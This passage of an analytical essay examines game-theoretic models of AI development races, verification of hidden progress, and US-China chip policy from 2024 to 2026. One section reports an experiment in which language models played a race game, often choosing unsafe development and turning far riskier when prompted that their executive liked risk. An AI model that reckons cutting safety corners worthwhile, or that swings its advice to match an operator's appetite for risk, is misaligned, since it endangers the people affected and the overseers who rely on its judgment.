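| **Paces until the rival draws level, then races** | Races throughout | 0.340 |
| **Paces throughout** | Races until level, then paces | 0.370 |

In the last two rows, the leader slows down in the same way until the firms draw level. Slowing down is the leader's best choice if the rival then paces, but if the rival keeps racing, the leader gives up its lead for a short period of safety.

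In the pacing strategy, the leader lets its rival catch up. If the follower slowed down too soon, the leader would have to wait longer, which would make waiting less attractive. If this model applied to the United States and China, restraint would require Washington to accept losing its lead. People who want to secure a lead before slowing down are asking for nearly the opposite.

Other models give more reason for hope about slowing down alone. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they find that if one company can convince its competitors that it will move more cautiously, the competitors should slow down too. This doesn't contradict Fudenberg and Koh's result, because the rival in their failed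 slowdown races regardless.

The economist Li Gan takes a position between them in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models three laboratories competing for a commercial prize. If one laboratory adopts the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow only part of the way. In his main case, they don't respond at all to a small slowdown. If the prize were smaller relative to the business that each laboratory would keep anyway, they would respond by speeding up.

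### Cutting the top speed

Fudenberg and Koh fix the top speed at 1, but their model is easy to extend to a technical slowdown that holds both firms back. If the top speed is v and the hazard is the same everywhere beyond the threshold, the cutoffs become (v − g)(α − β) and (v − g)α. The table keeps α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, and uses invented hazards.

| Top speed | Hazard | Cutoffs | What is stable |
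|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.3 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Only racing |
| **0.7** | 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.4 | Both |
| **0.6** | 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.2 | Only pacing |
| **0.6** | 0.05 | 0.1 and 0.2 | Only racing |

A firm gains by racing only to the extent that AI can advance faster than safety, which has a speed of 0.5 in this model. Cutting AI's top speed from 1 to 0.6 shrinks that margin from 0.5 to 0.1, so a danger that once seemed worth accepting no longer does. A smaller cut, to 0.7, makes pacing possible but not certain, and the firms would still have to trust each other. If the top speed fell to 0.5, AI could not advance faster than safety, so the firms would not need an agreement.

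In the last row, the slowdown has also made AI much less dangerous, and the firms race again. They are safer than they were at full speed, but they would again earn less by pacing together than by racing together. Slower progress makes restraint more likely only if it reduces the danger by less than it reduces the gain from racing.

How much the danger would fall depends on where it comes from. Gan separates the danger of having a powerful system in use from the danger of building a more powerful one whose properties nobody yet knows. He assumes each accounts for half of the total at full speed. Suppose the hazard at full speed is 0.3 and the top speed is cut to 0.6. If half of the hazard shrank in proportion to the top speed, the total would fall to 0.24 and pacing would still be the only stable choice. If all of it did, the total would fall to 0.18, and pacing and racing would both be stable.

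The result is weaker if crossing the threshold is harmless at first and the hazard climbs steadily from zero. Slowing down then delays the higher hazards, so the danger firms expect falls along with the gain from racing. Suppose r is 3 and the hazard rises by 2 for each unit that the frontier moves past safety. At full speed the effective hazard is about 0.37, below the lower cutoff of 0.5. At a top speed of 0.6 it is about 0.08, still below the new cutoff of 0.1. With that slope, no slowdown that leaves AI faster than safety would make pacing stable. If the hazard instead rises by 6.4 per unit, which gives the effective hazard of 0.9 in Fudenberg and Koh's example, the same slowdown cuts the effective hazard to about 0.23. This is just above the new upper cutoff of 0.2, so pacing becomes the only stable choice.

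People who expect danger to appear suddenly at some level of capability therefore have more reason to hope that slower progress would lead to restraint than people who expect danger to build gradually.

### Progress that rivals can't see

So far each firm has been able to see exactly how capable its rival is. Real companies test and use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the model is hidden from the rival and brings neither profit nor risk.

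A firm can cheat by racing while its rival paces. During the delay before the rival finds out, the firm gains a lead of (1 − g) × delay. The rival then races too, but never catches up. With a delay of 0.2 and g at 0.5, the lead is 0.1, and with β at 1, the cheating firm's profit stays about 11% higher than if both had raced from the start.

Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay is, and above the upper cutoff it can survive any delay. Between the cutoffs, it can survive delays up to a maximum length. The table shows this maximum for constant hazards, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3. The figures come from Fudenberg and Koh's formula, but the inputs are invented and the units of time don't correspond to months.

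| Hazard | Longest delay that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| **0.6** | 0.09 |
| **0.7** | 0.20 |
| **0.8** | 0.35 |
| **0.9** | 0.61 |

Near the lower cutoff, the firms would lose little by racing again, so even a small hidden lead is tempting. Near the upper cutoff, the threat of a renewed race deters much longer deceptions.

A slower top speed helps here too, because a firm gains less ground in secret. If the hazard stays at 0.3, cutting the top speed from 0.75 to 0.7 raises the longest tolerable delay from 0.09 to 0.27. This partly addresses Sarah Kreps's worry that slow progress gives states more time to misjudge each other, because each month of hidden progress would matter less.

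Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by having METR evaluators work inside the company. This supports the first of Amodei's three steps and gives firms a selfish reason to take it, because a company that lets evaluators in makes it safer for its rivals to hold back. But even if firms can see each other's progress without delay, both may still race if each expects the other to, and below the lower cutoff they would race anyway.

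Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, gives another reason for caution. In its model, each firm suspects that the other might be the kind that never stops. A firm that could quickly detect a rival's stop has less reason to stop first, because it loses little by waiting. If trust is moderate, faster detection can at first destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, and restore it only once detection is fast enough. The result differs from that of the pacing model partly because stopping is permanent. A firm that has stopped can't punish a rival that carries on, whereas a firm that is pacing can speed up again.

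### Where safety progress comes from

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that safety improves at the same speed whatever the firms do. Faster safety progress favours pacing, since firms can grow more quickly without taking risks and have less to gain by going faster still. But safety research also needs chips and new models, so it may slow when AI progress does. If it slowed in proportion, from 0.5 to 0.3 when the top speed fell from 1 to 0.6, the cutoffs in the constant-risk example would be 0.3 and 0.6 instead of 0.1 and 0.2. A hazard of 0.3 would then be just enough to make pacing possible.

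Better safety research can also encourage haste. In Gan's model, it makes every later step less dangerous, so laboratories take those steps faster. He starts from a scenario in which racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure he takes from the AI Futures Project. If safety research became 25% more productive and nobody changed speed, the chance would fall to 63%. But the laboratories raise the share of their computing power devoted to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%.

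Larger safety budgets have a similar effect. When Gan makes every laboratory devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the laboratories put all of the remaining 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6%. Adding a common speed limit lowers it to 4.1%. The exact numbers depend on Gan's assumptions, but his model differs from Fudenberg and Koh's in a basic way. In theirs, better safety makes it easier for rivals to slow down, while in his it gives each of them a reason to speed up. Which effect occurs depends largely on whether firms see safety as a limit they can stay within or as something that makes any given speed less dangerous.

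### Whose losses count

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs firms only their profits. They point out that firms would slow down more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. Because the model omits this concern, it probably understates how much restraint is possible among people like Hassabis and Amodei, who say they fear for more than their companies.

The safest form of cooperation is also not always the most profitable for the firms. If profits grow fast enough relative to the discount rate and the hazard, two firms in the middle region can both earn more by taking turns to race than by pacing at the threshold. One waits while the other moves ahead, and then they swap. This is cooperation, since neither firm races while the other does, but it carries a risk of disaster that pacing avoids.

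The assumption that there are only two firms also matters. In Gan's model, a laboratory agrees to another month of delay only if that month cuts cumulative hazard by at least 5 percentage points with two laboratories, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. When there are more laboratories, each has more rivals to take the prize from and counts a smaller share of the danger it creates. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are all close to the frontier, so a two-firm model probably makes restraint among them look too easy.

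### From companies to countries

Fudenberg and Koh say only that they think their results might apply to the United States and China. Governments have different aims from companies. For a government, a disaster would be far worse than lost profits, which favours pacing. But governments also care a great deal about relative power, which in the model means β is close to α.

In this model, greater concern about relative power makes a deal to slow down more valuable but also more dependent on verification. With α at 2 and g at 0.5, raising β from 1 to 1.9 lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.05 and leaves the second at 1.0. At a hazard of 0.3, two companies with β at 1 would only race, but two governments with β at 1.9 could pace, because running side by side would gain them almost nothing. The governments could also race, and with r at 3 pacing would survive only if each could see the other's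 progress within about 0.1 units of time.

The model has no finish line, so it describes what Prasad and Welch call an indefinite race. If a government believed that the first country to reach superintelligence could disarm its rival, it would have to weigh a loss it could not reverse by racing later. A delay in detection would then be much more dangerous than it is for two firms whose profits gradually diverge.

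Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models countries directly and finds that the same delay becomes more dangerous over time. In Gan's example, the United States and China agree to pause at the frontier, with China six months behind. If China secretly resumed at once, it would need 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, doubling it every six months. If China secretly resumed after two years, it could catch up in 5.7 months.

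The shorter the time left to respond, the more each country must spend on monitoring to deter a breakout. In the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, which happens shortly before month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. If the countries also carry out matching safety research that each can verify, the agreement lasts until about month 25. Gan's payoffs are assumptions, so these dates aren't forecasts.

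In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace forever because a hidden lead of a given length is worth the same in year ten as in year one. Countries in Gan's model can't, because a secret project gets faster as chips accumulate. The cause of a technical slowdown could therefore affect how long an agreement lasts. A shortage of chips or electricity would slow the growth in computing power and give inspectors more time. If progress slowed because researchers had run out of ideas, data centres could keep growing, ready for whichever country found the next idea first.

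## How the size of the gap affects safety choices

A slowdown could bring China level with the United States, especially if US progress stalls first. In the pacing model, restraint required the leader to let its rival catch up. A leader with a rival close behind has less time to spend on safety, but it is also less sure of winning and so has more reason to make a deal. Researchers disagree about which effect is stronger.

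### Safety as a fraction of the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this danger that several later models extend. In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works properly. If the system doesn't, it causes a disaster for everyone, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

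A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. With an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, and it would then win with a more dangerous system. It prefers to lose as long as:

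(1 − e) × leader's safety ≥ leader's safety − Δ

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without tempting the runner-up to overtake. If the gap is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety. If the gap is smaller, halving it halves the leader's safety level.

The gap is measured on the same scale as the delay from precautions, so a leader with a gap of 1 could take every precaution and still tie with a rival that took none. If complete safety takes an extra year, a four-month lead is a gap of one third. The table uses that assumption and an enmity of 0.5 to apply the formula to some of the slowdowns described earlier.

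| What happens | Follower's lag | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody slows** | 4 months | 0.67 | 33% |
| **Only the leader slows, until the follower draws level** | 0 months | 0 | 100% |
| **Both slow, and the follower trails because it copies** | 4 months | 0.67 | 33% |
| **Both slow, and the follower trails because it lacks chips** | 12 months | 1 | 0% |

A technical slowdown that affects both sides can thus make the leader much safer, but only if the follower's lag in months grows. The model's result that a tie makes disaster certain is too extreme to believe, because in the model only the race affects safety. Real companies also face pressure from laws, customers and their own engineers. Still, the model gives a clear reason to worry about a slowdown that affects only the leader.

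Adding teams usually reduces safety, partly because the gap between the best two is then likely to be smaller. Similarly, according to Gan's summary, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use a different model to show that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

Enmity is easier to change than the gap. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every company to give away part of its profits from AI if they are enormous. Losing then matters less, because the winner keeps less and some of the money goes to causes that the losers also value. If companies pledge half the prize and consider the donations only 20% as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. That is smaller than the gap of one third in the example, so the leader would take every precaution without lengthening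 its lead.

Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain by signing the promise, and gain most when the race is most dangerous. They suggest that it should bind only if every competitor signs. But a winner with very powerful AI might be strong enough to break its promise, and no court could make a government keep one.

### The danger of knowing who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams take fewer precautions when they know more about each other's capabilities. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas. The capability range is how far apart the teams' capabilities can be, and a wide range means skill matters more to winning than cutting corners does.

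| Race | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1, range 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5, range 0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1, range 2** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands might be about to win anyway, and then cutting precautions would only endanger its own victory. A team that knows it is second has less to lose by cutting them. Ignorance is safest in every row, but the second row shows that if teams know their own capability, it can be safer for them to know their rivals' too.

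The pacing model gave the opposite result, because its firms can punish a cheat only after discovering it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses once, so it can use information to judge whom it could beat but not to enforce restraint. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Evaluators inside companies might avoid some of this conflict by confirming that a company is keeping to agreed precautions without publishing how far ahead it is.

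### When disaster is worse than defeat

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team's lowest payoff is 0, which it gets from either a disaster or a loss to a hated rival. But a government might think human extinction far worse than coming second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in a model of two countries that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all), and C can be any size.

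If both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + exp(−gap/uncertainty))

With a capability gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if uncertainty is 0.1 and a 73% chance if it is 0.2. If the countries are level, each has a 50% chance. A country that races against one that pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability, but if it wins, its system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base that 15% on surveys of AI researchers, which vary widely.

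The model has four possible outcomes. In Preemption, both countries race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, as in the trust dilemma, it is stable for both to race and also for both to pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The table shows which outcome to expect for different values of C. The values come from the formulas in the paper's appendix, for a winner-takes-all race with an uncertainty of 0.1.

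| Gap | Preemption | Trust or Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | C below 1.6 | Trust, from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| **0.1** | C below 2.8 | Trust, from 2.8 to 4.3 | C above 4.3 |
| **0.2** | C below 1.4 | Subversion, from 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |

Narrowing the gap can therefore help or hurt. Suppose governments think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good (C = 2). With a gap of 0.2, the leader pauses and the follower races. With a gap of 0.1, the leader races too, because the follower is close enough to be a serious threat. If the countries are level, a joint pause becomes possible, since the follower no longer has to gamble for a reasonable chance of winning. But if C is 4, both countries pause at a gap of 0.2, and closing the gap makes a race possible again.

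Roussel and colleagues write that Preemption dominates when the countries are nearly level. Their formulas support this when the gap is small but not zero. At exact parity, a joint pause can be stable at a lower C than with a gap of 0.2, but a joint race also remains stable until C reaches 8.9, so the pause depends on trust.

Slower progress could also change the other quantities in the model. It might raise uncertainty by making leaders less sure that racing would lead to superintelligence. With a gap of 0.2, raising uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the C needed for a joint pause from 3.6 to 1.6. If slower progress also made a lead less decisive, W would fall. With the same gap and uncertainty still at 0.1, cutting W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the necessary C from 3.6 to 2.2. These effects could outweigh the danger of a closer contest. If C is 4 and a slowdown both brings the countries level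 and doubles uncertainty, a joint pause is still the only stable outcome.

However, a stall doesn't fit well with what the model treats as greater uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues describe uncertainty partly as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formula somebody always wins, so more uncertainty only moves the odds closer to even. A government that doubted anyone could succeed would have another reason to avoid an expensive race, and the model leaves that reason out.

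The paper's version of a pause is also unusual, because a country that pauses can still win. With a gap of 0.2 and uncertainty of 0.1, a leader that pauses while its rival races keeps a 62% chance of winning, which is why Subversion is possible. As of May 2026, the paper had not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely. Both facts are reasons to check the paper's assumptions, though neither is a flaw in its mathematics.

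*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which the players race however large the catastrophe would be. Both suffer the disaster whoever causes it, so it doesn't affect the choice between moving first and letting the rival move first. That reasoning holds if the rival will take the same risk anyway. It doesn't apply to a country that can still win while being careful, because that country's own pause makes a safe outcome more likely.

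The follower in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* may have little such power. With a gap of 0.2 and uncertainty of 0.1, it has only a 3% chance of winning if it pauses while the leader races. It would keep racing against that leader unless C were above 16. If a narrow gap makes people in Washington feel they must race, Beijing may have almost no reason to pause alone.

### Whether parity favours a truce

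DeepSeek's success in early 2025 led many Americans to call for a faster race. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, drew the opposite conclusion. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. It might make sense to run if you start half a mile from the finish and your opponent starts ten miles away, but two runners who start level would do better to cancel the race.

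Suppose each country values winning at 1, a truce at 0.6 and losing at 0. If the leading country cares only about the average result, it accepts the truce when its chance of winning is below 60%. The formula in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives a country with a lead of 0.2 an 88% or 73% chance of winning, depending on uncertainty, so it would refuse. With an uncertainty of 0.1, it would accept only once the gap had shrunk to about 0.04. A government that dreaded losing might accept with a somewhat wider gap, and Goldstein and Salib think both governments should dread it.

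They add an argument about momentum. If a small lead is worth little and a large one a great deal, extra effort brings the least benefit when the rivals are level. In their example, AI that is 5% better might bring an extra 5% of world output, while AI that is 10% better might bring 20%, so the first five points of advantage are worth 5% and the next five are worth 15%. A country that is level has to spend heavily before its lead is worth much, and its rival can match the spending.

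This holds only if the race has no finish line. If the first country to reach a certain capability takes everything, extra effort matters most when the rivals are level, as it did in the patent races described earlier. Momentum also gives a government a reason to break a tie before its rival does, if it expects a small lead to grow into a large one.

Firms in the patent-race models also can't choose a truce. They can only race or give up, so it isn't surprising that they race hard when they are close. Goldstein and Salib describe what two governments should prefer if a truce is available, whereas the patent-race models describe what rivals do without one. Both can be right about the same narrow gap, which would make a deal more attractive to the leader but also make a failed deal more dangerous.

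The deal Goldstein and Salib propose is a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive. The two countries would share control equally, and the laboratory would stay at the frontier so that both got the best systems at the same time. They cite the New START treaty between the United States and Russia as evidence that rivals can inspect each other's most dangerous weapons, though its inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. Each country would still worry that the other secretly had a better system. Salib's later proposal, to bargain by threatening to throttle China, relies instead on an American advantage.

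### A laboratory race

In the short races that Han and colleagues simulated, the range of risks in which copying success leads to a bad outcome depends on how much faster careless developers move. If they move s times as fast as careful ones, everyone would be better off taking precautions once the risk of a setback passes 1 − 1/s, but careful strategies don't spread until it passes 1 − 1/(3s). When careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, these limits are the 33% and 78% given earlier. If they were only 1.2 times as fast, the limits would be 17% and 72%.

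A technical slowdown could have this effect if chips, rather than safety tests, were holding developers up. Careful strategies would then need a slightly lower risk to spread, but the race would lead to a bad outcome over a wider range. The simulation doesn't show what happens when a developer falls behind and knows it, because each strategy either ignores the rival or copies its last move.

Fernández Domingos and Han turned a similar race into a game and recruited people online to play it in pairs, with each player acting as a technology company. In every round, both players chose to develop safely or unsafely. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately. If both players chose the same way, each earned 1 unit for a safe choice or 2 for an unsafe one. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units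 and the safe player 0.6. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

The winner then risked losing everything. A winner who had been unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version, and one who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk. The table shows the average earnings of players who stick to one choice for the expected nine rounds. The last column shows what a safe player earns against an unsafe rival.

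| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| **60%** | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| **90%** | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

With a 10% risk, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the rival does. With a 60% or 90% risk, two players limited to these fixed choices face a trust dilemma. More flexible players could do better, for instance by starting with an unsafe step and then copying their rival.

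Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. Among the 338 people in the main analysis, players were unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels, even though a winner who never played safe was almost certain to be caught out at 90%. In a 10% version the researchers added, players were unsafe 64% of the time. That group took part months later and came from a different mix of countries, with 69% from South Africa compared with 23% in the 60% group, so the lower risk may not be the only reason for the higher figure.

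The more interesting results come from analyses the researchers chose after seeing the data. In their fullest analysis, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 for a player who had just played safe. That would turn a 50% chance of an unsafe choice into about 65%. A simpler analysis gives a factor of about 2.3. The type of analysis they had planned in advance gives about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Players probably did respond to their rivals' choices, but the size of the response is uncertain.

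The evidence about the gap is weaker, despite the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In the fullest analysis, when both players had just been safe, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of being unsafe by about a quarter. The result was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first choices. In a simpler version of the analysis, the result reversed, and being further ahead went with higher odds of being unsafe. Unsafe steps also put players ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that got them there.

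The rules may also have encouraged trailing players to take unsafe steps, because only winners and tied players could suffer a setback and a player that stayed behind risked nothing. In a real race, an AI disaster could hurt everyone, including the government that caused it, so a losing government should find a last-minute gamble less attractive.

Every version of the game had the same steps, prize and ending rule, so the experiment can't show whether slower progress makes people more careful. It tested only how people treat a rival at one pace of progress. An experiment on the main question would need to shorten both players' steps or move the prize further away, and separately vary the starting gap.

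### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Han and Fernández Domingos, had language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People averaged 56%, but they differed from one another far more than copies of any one model did.

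Some models' choices depended strongly on the risk that people had mostly ignored. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe on almost every turn when the maximum risk was low and on almost none when it was high. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, the rival's last move best predicted an unsafe choice. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on its position. In races with three to five players, it was unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last.

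Pham and colleagues easily overturned that pattern by telling GPT-5-nano that its company's executive liked taking risks. The model then made unsafe choices more often when it was in the lead than when it was in last place, perhaps because unsafe choices had put it in the lead. Across the models they tested this way, changing the executive from very cautious to very bold raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. If a company used such a model to advise on a real race, the advice might reflect whatever attitude the company's instructions contained.

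It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The stronger models may have done better, but a sensible-looking choice doesn't prove that a model had correctly worked out its position in the race. The results are better evidence of how models might behave as automated competitors than of how governments would behave.

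### From volunteers to governments

The human players received £2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of up to £5. They played against strangers for about 20 minutes and could not talk, sign an agreement or inspect each other's work. They did not answer to voters, generals or investors. A government choosing how fast to build superintelligence would have more time, more advice and far more to lose.

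Despite its small stakes, the experiment shows that people can answer one unsafe move with another without any history of hostility, ideology or fear of conquest. Governments are run by people, so one that sees its rival cut corners might react in a similar way, especially if it has to decide quickly. This is some support for treating the contest as a trust dilemma.

The experiment's numbers are not a sound basis for predicting what states will do. With larger stakes, leaders might take more care for fear of a real disaster, or less for fear of a real defeat. Governments can also send inspectors or negotiate a pause, which the players could not do. A version of the experiment that let players talk and make binding agreements would show whether those who are level in the race are more willing to accept a truce, as Goldstein and Salib expect.

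## How rivalry responded to changes in pace, 2024 to 2026

Between late 2024 and the end of 2026, AI progress seemed to stall twice and leap ahead twice. If slower progress cools the race, companies and governments should have hurried less when they thought a stall had begun. Three indicators give a rough idea of whether they did: how much the largest companies planned to spend, whether Washington tightened or loosened its chip controls, and what US and Chinese officials said.

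Epoch AI's index kept rising at about 14 points a year through both apparent stalls. The stalls are still useful evidence because people act on what they believe about progress, but they test only the claim that rivalry eases when the prize seems further away. A mistaken impression of a slowdown gives researchers no extra time and doesn't change the gap.

### Late 2024: reports of diminishing returns

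In November 2024, The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that leading American developers were gaining less than they expected from training larger models on more data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had long advocated that method, told Reuters that its results had plateaued.

Companies did not cut their plans. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June 2025. The Biden administration tightened its export controls. In December 2024 it restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, a component of advanced AI chips, and put 140 companies and other organisations on a trade blacklist. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chip-makers and arms manufacturers use. In January 2025 Biden issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have regulated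 sales of advanced chips to most of the world.

Official statements showed both cooperation and rivalry. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Three days later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Both must have been in preparation before the first reports of a plateau appeared a few days earlier, so neither is much evidence of how people reacted to those reports. The impression of a stall didn't last long. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model with much better results in mathematics and programming.

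### January 2025: DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's R1 changed people's view of the gap between US and Chinese AI more than it advanced the frontier. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which was four months old by then. A week after R1 appeared, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared cheaper training would reduce demand for its chips.

The big technology companies acted as though the opposite were true. In early February, Alphabet said it would invest about $75 billion in 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both far more than in 2024. Alibaba announced its $53 billion plan later that month. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre plan, the day after R1's release, so they must have prepared it before they knew how R1 would be received.

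Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. In April, his administration began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls, and sales to China stopped. In patent-race models, a leader responds this way when a follower suddenly appears close behind. But Trump was also fighting a trade war, and raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145% that same month, so R1 was probably one of several reasons for the H20 decision. In May, the administration loosened the planned controls on countries other than China by saying it would drop Biden's Diffusion Rule.

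### August 2025: GPT-5

GPT-5 disappointed many users and commentators, who had expected a much larger jump from GPT-4. Around this time, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. If fear of imminent AGI drove the race, the months after GPT-5 were a likely time for it to cool.

The US did loosen its chip export controls. In August, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December he allowed sales of the more powerful H200. However, Nvidia had already announced in July, before GPT-5 came out, that Washington would permit H20 sales again. China also had strong leverage from rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need, and its threat to restrict their export helped bring about a trade truce in October. Disappointment with GPT-5 can't have started the loosening, but it may have made it easier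 to continue.

Selling chips to China probably didn't mean less rivalry, either. Under David Sacks's definition of winning, a Chinese company buying Nvidia's chips counted towards a US victory. The sales look more like the shift that sceptics of a slowdown predict, from competing on better models to competing for market share.

Spending kept rising. Alphabet raised its 2025 plan from $85 billion in July to more than $90 billion in October. In November, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, and comparing it to the Manhattan Project. Many people had just concluded that AGI was further away, so these events lend some support to the view that the race narrative depends little on the state of the technology.

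### 2026: rapid gains

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, up from roughly $400 billion the year before. American chip policy changed little until 16 November, when the Commerce Department restricted China's use of advanced chips in other countries. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* explains that suppliers now need permission to sell to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, with a limit roughly equal to 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because American officials think chips sent there are more likely to end up in China. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese customers must identify who is using their machines, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access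 to American AI* (2026).

The rule could matter a great deal. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Scott Alexander assumes that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years. On that assumption, if China lost a quarter of its capacity and could not replace it, the American lead would grow by about one and a half to three months.

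Something other than fast progress may have prompted the rule. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities reportedly suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the accusation groundless. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, wrote on X that this controversy led to the rule. Congress had also been pressing for such controls for months, and the House passed a bill on remote access in January.

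| Episode | Planned company spending | US chip controls | Official statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Late 2024: apparent stall** | Rose | Tightened | A nuclear weapons agreement, and a call for a Manhattan Project |
| **January 2025: R1 narrows the gap** | Rose | Tightened for China | R1 is a "wake-up call" |
| **August 2025: GPT-5 disappoints** | Rose | Loosened | Doubts about AGI, but the language of a race continues |
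| **2026: rapid gains** | Rose | Little change, then tightened in November | Talks on AI risk, and more language of a race |

Spending rose in every episode, so it gives no sign that rivalry eased when progress seemed slow. Chip controls loosened after one apparent stall and tightened after the other. Official talks about AI went furthest in 2026, when the frontier was moving fast, which is the opposite of what one would expect if slower progress cooled the race. This is easier to explain with the trust dilemma, in which rivals have more reason to hold back when they think the danger is greater. By September 2026, AI agents had attacked real companies, which gave both governments a new danger to worry about.

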